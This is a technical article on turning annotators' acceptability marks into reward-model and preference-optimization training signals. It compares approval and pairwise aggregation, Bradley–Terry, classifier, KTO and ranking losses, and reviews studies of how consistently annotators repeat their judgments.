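If annotators are reporting their own standards, none of their judgments are mistakes, and choosing how to combine them means choosing whose wishes count. Suppose response A contains a mild joke about a politician, and response B is the same answer without the joke. Six of ten annotators prefer A but accept both. The other four accept only B. A wins a pairwise vote 6 to 4, but B wins 10 to 6 when we count how many annotators accept each response.

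With only ten annotators, either result could be due to chance. A wins six of the ten pairwise votes, which gives the same interval as before, 31% to 83%. Only four annotators approve one of A and B but not the other. All four approve the same one, but four coin tosses also land the same way one time in eight. If a large population has the same proportions as these ten, though, the two rules really do disagree.

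The argument for A is that most people prefer it. B wins by approval only because the six people who prefer A also accept B, and the count doesn't record their preference. If they had marked only A, A would have won by 6 to 4. An approval count therefore gives people who want to influence the result a reason to leave acceptable options unmarked.

The case for B is that all ten people find it acceptable. A developer who trains one model for everybody has to give them all the same kind of answer, and choosing A gives four of them an answer they reject in order to give six an answer they prefer. The votes and acceptability marks don't show how much the six prefer A, so they can't determine which answer has the higher average rating. Suppose the six rate A at 9 and B at 7, while the four rate A at 4 and B at 8. B then has the higher average, 7.4 against 7.0. If the six instead rate A at 10 and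 B at 6.5, while the four rate A at 5.5 and B at 7, A has the higher average, 8.2 against 6.7. With an acceptability threshold of 6, both sets of ratings produce the same votes and marks.

Approval also depends on where people set the threshold. The table uses the original ratings, in which B has the slightly higher average:

| Everyone's threshold | Approvals for A | Approvals for B | Winner by approval |
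|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | B |
| 7.5 | 6 | 4 | A |
| 8.5 | 6 | 0 | A |

B wins only when the threshold lies between 4 and 7. Asking "Could you use this response?" might set the threshold in that range, while "Would you be happy with this response?" might push it above 7 and make A the winner. A wins the pairwise comparison 6 to 4 wherever the threshold lies. The wording of an acceptability question can therefore change which response wins, which is a strong reason to fix the wording before looking at any results.

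The threshold model doesn't solve this problem. Four of the ten people accept only B and nobody accepts only A, so the model gives B a higher score and treats the six who accepted both as more lenient. This fits the marks perfectly, but those six prefer A, which would be visible if annotators had also starred their favourite.

Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, prove that approval voting agrees with majority rule when every voter sorts the candidates into two groups and is indifferent within each group. Approval voting then elects a Condorcet candidate, one that no rival can beat in a head-to-head majority vote, and it is the only single-ballot system without rankings that guarantees this. The six annotators don't meet this condition because they accept both responses but prefer A. Brams and Fishburn concede that the picture is "less clear" for such preferences. Fishburn and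 Brams (1981), in *Approval voting, Condorcet's principle, and runoff elections*, argue that sincere approval votes can still elect the Condorcet candidate. In the example, they do if the six annotators mark only A, which is a sincere vote from someone with a high threshold.

Brams and Fishburn also describe a real election in which the voting rule probably affected the result, New York's 1970 US Senate race. The conservative James Buckley won with 39% of the vote, while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, split the rest with 37% and 24%. By one estimate, Goodell would have won under approval voting, with approval from about 59% of voters against about 55% for each of the others, because supporters of both his rivals found him tolerable.

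Critics say that approval voting rewards blandness for this reason. Brams (1988), in *Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?*, replies that it keeps out extreme candidates whom the largest group favours but the majority can't stand. That is a good defence in a case like Buckley's, but it doesn't cover response A, which is the majority's first choice.

A developer who collects both marks and favourites can make the trade-off explicit. She might require an approval share of at least 50% and then choose the majority's favourite among the responses that pass, which gives A. If she required 80%, A would fail and she would choose B. Setting the threshold is still a judgment about how many people a response may put off.

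### How Bradley–Terry training settles disagreements

Pairwise data don't guarantee a majority result either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses as implicit voting rules. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each response, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda score rather than by majority vote. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

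Training adjusts each response's learned score until its average predicted chance of winning equals its average observed chance, which is its Borda score. A higher learned score always means a higher predicted chance of winning, so ranking responses by learned score must give the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

The Borda count scores each response by the number of times it beats another on someone's list. With only two responses, the Borda winner is also the majority winner, but with three the two can differ. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Three rank the colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Blue is the first choice of a majority, but red has the highest Borda score, with 7 to blue's 6 and green's 2. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2.

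The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose the slate also contains a clumsier rewording of B, which everyone likes slightly less than B. The six rank A first, then B, then the rewording, while the four rank B first, then the rewording, then A. B now wins 14 comparisons and A wins 12, so Bradley–Terry training would favour B, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, because responses sampled from one model often express the same answer in slightly different words. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, but it requires deciding which responses count as close.

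Approval counts avoid this problem as long as annotators judge each response against a fixed threshold. Adding the rewording leaves B with ten approvals and A with six. But if annotators judge responses partly by comparing them with each other, an extra response can still change which of the others they approve.

Developers can change the rule without noticing. Many take a majority vote on each pair before training, to remove what they regard as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so taking majority votes first changes the winner from red to blue.

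Real reward models also can't score each response independently. They calculate scores from shared parameters, so adjusting these to fit one comparison affects the others. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of a model whose score must be a multiple of a single feature. If three responses have feature values of 0, 1 and 2, the middle one can never come first, even if everyone likes it best. Earlier work had shown that a model of this kind, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or a similar one, can rank a response above another that every annotator prefers. Nasipuri and colleagues make the model contradict majority or unanimous preferences 16% less often on one real dataset. Collecting acceptability sets wouldn't remove this problem, since the same limited model would have to fit them.

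Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Bradley–Terry reward with a maximal lottery, which gives each response a probability of being picked. The probabilities are chosen so that no other set of probabilities would win a majority vote against them on average. If one response beats every other head to head, the lottery always picks it. If response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by equal margins, the lottery picks each a third of the time. The researchers prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model directly on pairwise preferences without a reward score, approximates such a lottery.

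Halpern and colleagues report a guarantee for this approach. They assume that each annotator's true rating of a response lies between 0 and 1, and that the log-odds of her preferring one response to another are $\eta$ times the difference in her ratings. The guarantee bounds the ratio of the best achievable average rating to the average rating of the response that a method picks, in the worst case that fits the data. For large $\eta$, this ratio can reach about $\eta$ or more with Bradley–Terry training. A maximal lottery keeps it to about $\eta/2$, the lowest bound that any method can guarantee from one comparison per annotator.

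But with A and B, a maximal lottery would always choose A, whether or not the slate contained the rewording. The proposed fix follows the majority more closely, so it doesn't help a developer who worries about the four people who reject A.

Collecting more information from each person would help, because a single comparison per person can't distinguish indifference from a split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per annotator, or a choice of the best of three responses, can reveal the mix of preferences under certain assumptions. An acceptability set also contains several judgments from one person, and it would distinguish the two cases if indifferent people accepted both responses and people with strong views accepted only their favourite. But most of the methods in the survey take only pairwise preferences as input, and the results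 on richer feedback don't cover acceptance marks. Proving a similar result for acceptance marks would also require assumptions about where people set their thresholds.

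## Turning acceptability sets into a training signal

A developer who has collected acceptability sets still has to choose a loss. With some losses, a slate that the annotator accepted in full has no effect on training. With others, lenient annotators inflate the scores of the responses they judge.

The egg slate shows how the losses differ. An annotator accepts A (ten minutes, then cold water) and B ("About ten minutes"), and rejects C ("It depends on the egg") and D ("Three minutes"). Suppose a partly trained reward model scores the four responses 2, 1, 0 and −1. The order is already right, so the losses differ only in how they would change the scores next.

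### Pairs of accepted and rejected responses

The easiest way is to turn each set into discordant pairs and keep the Bradley–Terry loss, either in a reward model or in DPO. The annotator's set gives A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. With the scores above, the losses on these pairs are 0.13, 0.05, 0.31 and 0.13. The loss is largest for B over C because their scores are the closest.

She never compared B with C, though, so the developer needs a reason to treat her marks as a comparison. The threshold model provides one. Write $s_i$ for the score of response $i$ and $t$ for her threshold, and assume that her marks on different responses are independent once these numbers are fixed. Then

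$$P(\text{accepts } i \text{, rejects } j) = \frac{e^{s_i-t}}{(1+e^{s_i-t})(1+e^{s_j-t})}$$

$$P(\text{accepts } j \text{, rejects } i) = \frac{e^{s_j-t}}{(1+e^{s_i-t})(1+e^{s_j-t})}$$

The denominators are the same, and $e^{-t}$ is a factor of both numerators. Dividing the top line by the bottom one therefore leaves $e^{s_i-s_j}$, and

$$P(\text{accepts } i \mid \text{accepts exactly one of } i \text{ and } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

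This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the same scores and no threshold. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits the argument to a 1978 paper by Andrich, in which two candidates take the same test and exactly one passes.

B and C, with scores of 1 and 0, provide a simple check of the formula. An annotator with a threshold of 0 accepts B with probability 0.73 and C with probability 0.50. The probability that she accepts only B is 0.73 × 0.50 = 37%, and the probability that she accepts only C is 0.27 × 0.50 = 13%. Before rounding, the odds of accepting only B rather than only C are $e$ to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, matching the formula. The pair is discordant half the time.

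A stricter annotator changes only the number of usable pairs. With a threshold of 3, she would accept B 12% of the time and C 5% of the time. The pair would be discordant only 16% of the time, but when it was, the odds in favour of B would still be $e$ to 1. Any other shift in her standard, such as demanding more from medical answers than from recipes, also cancels if it applies to the whole slate.

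A developer could instead estimate every annotator's threshold along with the scores, but this can give the wrong scores when each person makes few marks. Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, note that if the number of items stays fixed, the estimated scores don't converge to the true ones as more people take part. Suppose everyone judges only B and C, whose true scores differ by 1. The best-fitting threshold for anyone who accepts just one of them is halfway between the two scores, and the estimated gap approaches 2 as more people take part.

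The derivation works only if annotators are slightly inconsistent. If they all agreed on the scores and applied their thresholds without error, every annotator who accepted only one of B and C would accept B, and no finite score gap would fit the data. The independence assumption fails if accepting A makes an annotator less willing to accept B. We also can't infer from the derivation which she would choose in a direct comparison of B and C, since she may care about different things when deciding what is best and what is good enough.

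**Overlapping pairs.** The four pairs from the egg slate come from only four marks, and each response appears in two pairs. This overlap makes the data look more plentiful than they are, though it doesn't bias the scores, because the odds hold for each pair separately. To avoid the overlap, Yang and Ma split each person's items at random into pairs that share no items, then keep the pairs with different marks. The egg slate can be split in three ways. Pairing A with B and C with D leaves no pairs to keep, and the other two splits leave two each.

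Random pairing discards some information, so Yang and Ma also repeat the pairing with new splits and average the results. A developer could get a similar effect by drawing new pairs on each pass through the data. The pairs also work with other estimators. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) applies Rank Centrality to them, which scores each item by how much time a random walk spends there when it tends to move towards winners.

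**Weighting.** A set with $m$ accepted responses out of $k$ gives $m(k-m)$ pairs, so evenly split slates count for more. With nine responses, accepting four gives 20 pairs and accepting one gives eight. To count every slate equally, a developer can divide by the number of pairs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{m(k-m)} \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \notin S} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $S$ is the acceptability set and $r_i$ is the reward model's score for response $i$. In the egg slate, the loss is the average of the four pair losses, 0.15. Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012), in *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, describe this weighting as typical in multi-label ranking, where a program ranks labels, such as the possible topics of an article, by how likely they are to apply. The weighting doesn't change the Bradley–Terry odds, because $m$, and therefore the weight,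 would be the same if an annotator had accepted C instead of B.

Equal weight isn't always better, however. The threshold also cancels from the probability of a whole set once we fix how many responses it contains:

$$P(S \mid m) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{i \in S} s_i\right)}{\sum_{|T|=m} \exp\left(\sum_{i \in T} s_i\right)}$$

The denominator sums over every possible set $T$ of $m$ responses. The egg slate has six possible sets of two, and the current scores give the set containing A and B a probability of 59%. Statisticians call fitting this formula conditional maximum likelihood. The method uses each slate once, without splitting it into pairs.

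When all the scores in a slate are equal, the summed pair losses push each score exactly $k/2$ times as hard as this formula does, however the slate is split. Under the threshold model, then, evenly split slates should get their extra weight, but the summed losses give large slates too much. Dividing the sum by $k$ corrects this. Dividing by $m(k-m)$ suits a developer who wants every slate that produces pairs to have the same influence.

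### A classifier of acceptability

A developer can also train the reward model to predict each mark. The model still outputs a score $r$, but $\sigma(r)$ is now the predicted probability that an annotator accepts the response. With $a = 1$ for an accepted response and $a = 0$ for a rejected one, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\big[a \log \sigma(r) + (1-a)\log(1-\sigma(r))\big]$$

For the egg slate, the losses on A, B, C and D are 0.13, 0.31, 0.69 and 0.31. Training changes each score by the learning rate times the mark minus the predicted probability, so A rises by 0.12 times the learning rate, B rises by 0.27 times, C falls by 0.50 times and D falls by 0.27 times. These changes don't sum to zero, because the predicted probabilities add up to 2.4 and the annotator accepted only two responses, so training lowers the scores overall.

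The classifier has a natural zero, the score at which acceptance and rejection are equally likely. Discordant pairs can't fix a zero because they depend only on differences between scores. The classifier also uses slates that an annotator accepted or rejected in full.

The weakness of this method is that it requires a record of who made each mark. If lenient annotators judge the recipes and strict ones judge the legal answers, the recipes will get higher scores. Replacing $\sigma(r)$ with $\sigma(r - t_a)$, where $t_a$ is the annotator's threshold, corrects for this if the annotators' assignments overlap and each annotator makes enough marks. For annotators with few marks, the developer can assume a distribution of thresholds and average over it, but the scores then depend on that assumption.

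**Training on approval shares.** When several people judge the same response, $a$ can be its approval share. If 18 of 20 annotators accept A, 15 accept B, six accept C and one accepts D, the scores that minimise the loss are the log-odds of those shares, which are 2.2, 1.1, −0.8 and −2.9. Multiplying each response's loss by its number of annotators gives the same result as training on the individual marks. Without this weighting, a response judged by two people would count as much as one judged by 20.

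Shares also give the model a target it can reach. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, point out that the standard pairwise loss treats the winner as certain to be preferred, which is true only if the gap between the scores is infinite. A single mark has the same problem, because the loss on an accepted response keeps falling as its score rises. Kim and colleagues replace certainty with a target probability $p = \sigma(\gamma\, d)$, where $d$ is the difference in rated quality and $\gamma$ sets how sharply preferences respond to it. The loss on a pair becomes

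$$-\big[p \log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + (1-p) \log \sigma(r_l - r_w)\big]$$

A developer could use the difference in log-odds of approval as $d$. For A and B, the difference is 1.1, so with $\gamma = 1$ the target is a 75% chance of preferring A. This would rank the two accepted responses without asking anyone to compare them, but the ranking is reliable only to the extent that annotators agree about quality and differ in strictness.

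**When tastes differ.** Using pairs removes the effect of differences in strictness, but differences in taste can still put responses in the wrong order. Suppose 100 people judge three responses, F, G and H. Fifty accept only F, 25 accept only G, 20 accept both G and H, and five accept nothing. F has an approval share of 50%, against 45% for G and 20% for H. F also beats G in discordant pairs by 50 to 45. Yet fitting scores to all the discordant pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss puts G about 0.1 points above F. This happens because G wins all 25 of its discordant pairs with H, while F wins only 50 of 70, and that advantage outweighs G's narrow loss to F.

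A classifier ranks F first. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a logistic loss on individual labels leads to the ranking that puts the fewest discordant pairs in the wrong order. Earlier work had shown that the usual pairwise losses may not. The proof uses the fact that people who accept both F and G add equally to both approval shares, so the difference between the shares equals the share who accept only F minus the share who accept only G. With equal weights, ranking by approval share therefore puts every pair in the right order.

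That guarantee matters less when data are scarce. *Rethinking and Reweighting the Univariate Losses for Multi-Label Ranking* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares upper limits on the error after training on a finite sample. The limit grows in proportion to the number of labels for the single-label loss, but only with the square root of that number for the pairwise loss. The paper proposes a reweighted single-label loss that achieves the square root but gives up the guarantee for unlimited data. For a slate of four responses, these factors are four and two, and both limits describe the worst case. It is better to choose based on how the annotators differ. Pairs are the better choice if they differ mainly in strictness, and the classifier is better if they differ mainly in taste, provided that similar groups of people judge each response.

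### Updating the language model directly

A developer can also skip the reward model and train the language model on the marks themselves. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced, needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. The KTO loss is the average over all responses of

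$$\lambda_y - v(x,y), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The term $r_\theta = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ measures how much more probable the response has become since training began. Training raises it for accepted responses and lowers it for rejected ones.

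The reference point $z_0$ is the average of the same quantity over responses that the current model would write to the prompt. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from where it started. Because it is subtracted, a crude change that makes every kind of response to a prompt more probable does not reduce the loss. To reduce it, the model has to learn what separates the desirable responses from the rest.

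Calculating $z_0$ exactly would mean generating new responses, which is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They match each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. They mismatch the pairs because responses that people chose as good or bad examples have unusually large log-ratios. With acceptability sets, a developer has to shuffle the data first, because if the four responses to the egg prompt sit next to each other in a batch, most of the "mismatched" responses will be real answers to the same question.

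The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off as a response moves away from the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest 0.1 as a default, with larger values for models that are already good. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the importance of desirable and undesirable examples. The leading $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies to the example, and its only purpose is to keep the loss from going below zero.

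If annotators accept most responses, the weights can be set to correct the imbalance. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $(\lambda_D n_D) / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5. If annotators accept 90% of responses and $\lambda_D$ is 1, $\lambda_U$ should therefore be between 6 and 9. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving undesirable examples still more weight when avoiding bad responses matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

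Suppose $\beta(r_\theta - z_0)$ is 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the four responses in the egg slate, and both weights are 1. The losses are then 0.12, 0.27, 0.50 and 0.27. The push on a response is largest near the reference point and fades in both directions, even when the model is badly wrong. If an accepted response had a value of −5, a classifier would push it up with a force of 0.99, and KTO with a force of 0.007 (before multiplying by $\beta$). Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage because such an example may be a labelling mistake, but they acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are correct and hard to learn. Similarly, if the model already strongly favours a response, a rejection would have little effect, whether it is a missed tick on a good response or a correct judgement of a bad one.

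Acceptability marks are a more natural input for KTO than forced choices. To use pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues label the winner desirable and the loser undesirable, a conversion they call naive. It would label B undesirable for losing to A, although the annotator would accept B, and label C desirable for beating D, although she would not accept C.

### Ties, subsets and ranked choices

None of these losses uses the fact that the annotator gave A and B the same mark. One way to use it is to call them a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, build two older models of ties into DPO, and the same formulas work for reward models. Let $d$ be the score of one response minus the score of the other. In the Rao–Kupper model, from 1967,

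$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

The idea is that a judge who perceives a difference smaller than $\alpha$ declares a tie. The Davidson model, from 1970, uses a constant $\nu$ instead:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\, P(\text{win})$$

Unlike Rao–Kupper, the Davidson model keeps the odds between winning and losing at $e^d$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues choose $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. A and B, whose scores differ by one point, then tie with probability 42% under Rao–Kupper and 47% under Davidson. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed judgment. When a pair is tied, the loss pulls the two scores together. For A and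 B, this pull is about three times as strong under Rao–Kupper as under Davidson.

A tie is a poor model of two ticks, because the annotator may be able to tell A and B apart even though both passed her threshold. Under the threshold model, the chance of giving two responses the same mark depends on how far they are from the threshold as well as on the gap between them. B and C get the same mark half the time from an annotator with a threshold of 0, and 84% of the time from one with a threshold of 3. In a tie model with a fixed $\alpha$ or $\nu$, the stricter annotator's extra matches would count as evidence that B and C are closer in quality. Tie losses are better suited to annotators who choose "No favourite" or say that two responses are equally good.

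Another option is to treat the set as an incomplete ranking, in which A and B come above C and D but the order within each pair is unknown. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each response from those that remain with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. The probability of the set is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that fit it. With the current scores, A then B has a probability of 43% and B then A has 20%, so the set has a probability of 63% and the loss is 0.46.

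The number of orders grows quickly. If an annotator accepts eight of nine responses, 40,320 orders fit. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, avoid listing them by showing that the sum equals a single integral:

$$P(S \text{ above the rest}) = \int_0^1 \prod_{i \in S}\left(1 - u^{\,e^{s_i}/R}\right) du, \qquad R = \sum_{j \notin S} e^{s_j}$$

A computer can approximate this by adding up the product at many values of $u$ between 0 and 1. Like conditional maximum likelihood, the formula takes the size of the set as given, so a slate with every response accepted provides no training signal. Plackett–Luce assumes that the annotator ranks the responses and marks the top few, while the threshold model behind conditional maximum likelihood assumes that she judges each one separately. Conditional maximum likelihood is a closer match because the annotator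 is instructed to judge each response separately.

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) presents a newer framework with a similar purpose, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO). It trains a language model directly on any judgment for which a choice model supplies a probability. The paper's objectives cover a pair, the single best response in a slate, and an ordered list of the top few. None of them takes an unordered set, so they can't be used with an acceptability set alone. But the framework requires only that the probability depend on the responses' rewards and be practical to calculate, so a developer could probably add the integral from Ma and colleagues.

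RCPO can be used unchanged if the annotator stars a favourite. If she accepts A and B and stars A, the result is an ordered top two, and the loss is $-\log 0.43$, or 0.85. If she accepts three responses and stars one, the other two have no order, but the method of Ma and colleagues can handle a favourite ranked above two accepted responses, which are in turn ranked above a rejected one.

RCPO can also use a model of people's choices that depends only on the order of the responses. When people pick a single favourite, the loss is roughly the number of responses that score above it. RCPO smooths this count so that training can reduce it gradually, and gives more weight to prompts on which people's choices vary less. As in KTO, pairs that the language model already gets clearly right or clearly wrong have little effect on training.

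### What each objective rewards

The table shows how strongly each loss would push the four scores, before the learning rate is applied. For KTO, the scores are $\beta(r_\theta - z_0)$. The losses have different scales, so the pattern within a row is more informative than the size of the numbers.

| Judgments and loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six forced choices, Bradley–Terry | +0.44 | +0.12 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
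| Four discordant pairs, Bradley–Terry | +0.17 | +0.39 | −0.39 | −0.17 |
| Discordant pairs, with A–B and C–D as ties, Rao–Kupper | +0.05 | +1.18 | −1.18 | −0.05 |
| A and B above C and D, Plackett–Luce | +0.09 | +0.31 | −0.29 | −0.11 |
| Individual marks, classifier | +0.12 | +0.27 | −0.50 | −0.27 |
| Individual marks, KTO | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

Training on forced choices pushes hardest on the best and worst responses, while every loss based on the acceptability set pushes harder on B and C, the two closest to the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

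The contrast is greater once the model improves. Suppose every score rises by four points, to 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the annotator accepts all four responses. The forced-choice row doesn't change. Discordant pairs and Plackett–Luce don't push any score up or down. The classifier and KTO still push every response up, but by less than 0.01 for A and B and less than 0.05 for D. Treating the responses as ties would lower A's score and raise D's.

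The scores then guide the language model. If training maximises reward with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes about 22,000 times what it was in the starting model. This is true whether the scores are 0 and 1 or 5 and 6.

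A developer with an acceptability classifier can instead use the predicted probability $\sigma(r)$ as the reward. Increasing $r$ from 0 to 1 then raises the reward by 0.23, while increasing $r$ from 5 to 6 raises the reward by 0.004. With the same $\beta$, the response with a score of 6 gains only 4% in relative probability over the one with a score of 5. The language model keeps roughly the mixture of good answers it started with, which may preserve variety but can't create variety that the starting model lacks. The reward no longer levels off if the developer passes the raw score $r$ to the optimiser, because $r$ has no upper limit even when it comes from a classifier.

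Forced choices don't necessarily destroy variety among equally good answers. Chen and colleagues show that if people choose each of two responses half the time, the ideal DPO model keeps their relative probability unchanged. The trouble starts when a trivial feature tips the balance. If 60% of annotators prefer the slightly longer of two good answers, the ideal DPO model multiplies its relative probability by

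$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

or about 58 when $\beta$ is 0.1. And if each pair has only one judgment, as is common, a coin flip looks to the loss like a clear preference. With acceptability marks, annotators who accept both answers provide no reason to favour either.

The same property is a drawback when small differences matter, because a saturated reward is nearly the same for an excellent essay and an acceptable one. A developer who wants to keep improving the model can add the starred favourites as extra pairs, so that the marks keep the rewards for bad responses low while the favourites help rank the good ones.

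### Signs of trouble

**Slates with everything accepted.** If annotators accept each response independently with 90% probability, they accept all four responses in 66% of slates. The average slate then yields 1.1 discordant pairs, compared with three from annotators who accept half the responses. Strict annotators therefore supply a disproportionate share of the pairs, and if they also have unusual tastes, the reward model will reflect those tastes. A developer should count discordant pairs by annotator as well as in total.

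**Class imbalance.** When 90% of responses are accepted, a classifier that predicts a 90% chance of acceptance for every response is right 90% of the time and has an average loss of 0.33. A trained model with a loss near 0.33 has learned almost nothing about the responses. Balanced accuracy can reveal this, as can checking how often the model scores accepted responses above rejected ones from the same slate.

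Giving rejections more weight helps, but a score of 0 then no longer means an even chance of acceptance. If each rejection counts nine times, a response that 90% of people accept scores 0. Adding $\log 9$, or 2.2, to every score restores the original meaning. In KTO, a different warning sign is that $r_\theta$ falls for both accepted and rejected responses, which Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute to a learning rate that is too high.

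A reward model's scores can reflect how lenient the annotators were. The annotator's identity isn't part of the model's input, but the model can memorise individual marks or learn that certain topics tend to pass because lenient annotators handled them. To check for this, a developer can compare each annotator's acceptance rate with the average score the model gives to the responses she judged. If slates were assigned to annotators at random, the two should be almost unrelated, and a clear correlation suggests memorising. If lenient and strict annotators judged different topics, a correlation could also mean that one topic had better responses, so some annotators need to judge both topics to separate the two explanations.

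## Whether annotators repeat and share their judgments

A judgment is useful for training only if it reflects something lasting about the response or the annotator. If an annotator would give the opposite answer next week, the model is learning from a nearly random label. Researchers have checked this for comparisons and ratings of model responses. Linguistics, where people judge whether sentences sound natural, is a better source for tests of several formats on the same material.

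### Repeating a comparison

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The model wrote one response in each pair with access to the participant's personal details, such as their job and tastes, and the other without it. Participants could rate either response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

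Ten people judged 75 pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They had preferred one response in every pair the first time, and they preferred the same one again in 51 pairs (68.0%). Someone who picks her usual favourite 80% of the time would also repeat her choice in 68% of pairs, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Participants repeated 34 of 46 "much better" choices (73.9%) but only 17 of 29 "slightly better" choices (58.6%). One would expect this pattern, but a gap this large would appear about one time in six by chance. The overall repeat rate was 68%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77% if we treat all 75 judgments as independent. The interval should be wider because the judgments came from only ten people.

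Participants in the study could answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may have been changes to a tie rather than reversals. If all of them were, and participants would have guessed when forced to choose, half would have matched and the figure would have been 84%. But a strict forced choice would also have included the pairs that participants called ties the first time, and ties were 18% of judgments in the full study. If guesses on those pairs match half the time, strict forced choice would have given between 65% and 78%.

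The researchers dropped the weak preferences. Of the 821 judgments that passed their quality checks, 673 favoured one response, but they used only the 291 "much better" judgments for their reward model. This left cleaner data but discarded nearly two-thirds of the judgments that had passed the checks.

### Repeating a rating

Ratings of single items are unstable too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked two existing datasets for inconsistent ratings. In PRISM, people scored model responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had rated and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. This was the case for 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

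Similar prompts can deserve different ratings, so these percentages probably overstate the problem. A better test uses three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers judged to mean the same thing. Annotators' two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 cases, but differed by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The changes in wording may have caused much of these differences, so the figures don't show how often people would change their minds about an identical prompt.

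PRISM does include cases where an annotator scored an identical response more than once. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases, but they chose only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. In 25 of the 44, the researchers thought the annotator had no real preference to report. They compare this with a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers.

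An acceptability mark would hide some of these changes. Suppose a score of 50 or more counts as acceptable. One annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and both pass. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, and both fail. But the greeting fails at 10 and passes at 100. Marks are less stable for responses near the threshold, where a move from 49 to 51 is enough to change them.

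Ghafouri and colleagues also removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators, which flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts therefore depend on which annotators are included, but this doesn't show that the original ones were wrong. The less consistent half of annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average, so the filter mostly removed lenient people. Strictness may also make people look consistent, since an annotator who rates nearly everything at 95 or above will rarely give two ratings that differ by 15 points.

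Some verdicts would also flip if annotators were removed at random. If 55 of 100 annotators call a prompt harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will have the opposite majority about 12% of the time. The 18.6% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the result of removing the same number of people at random.

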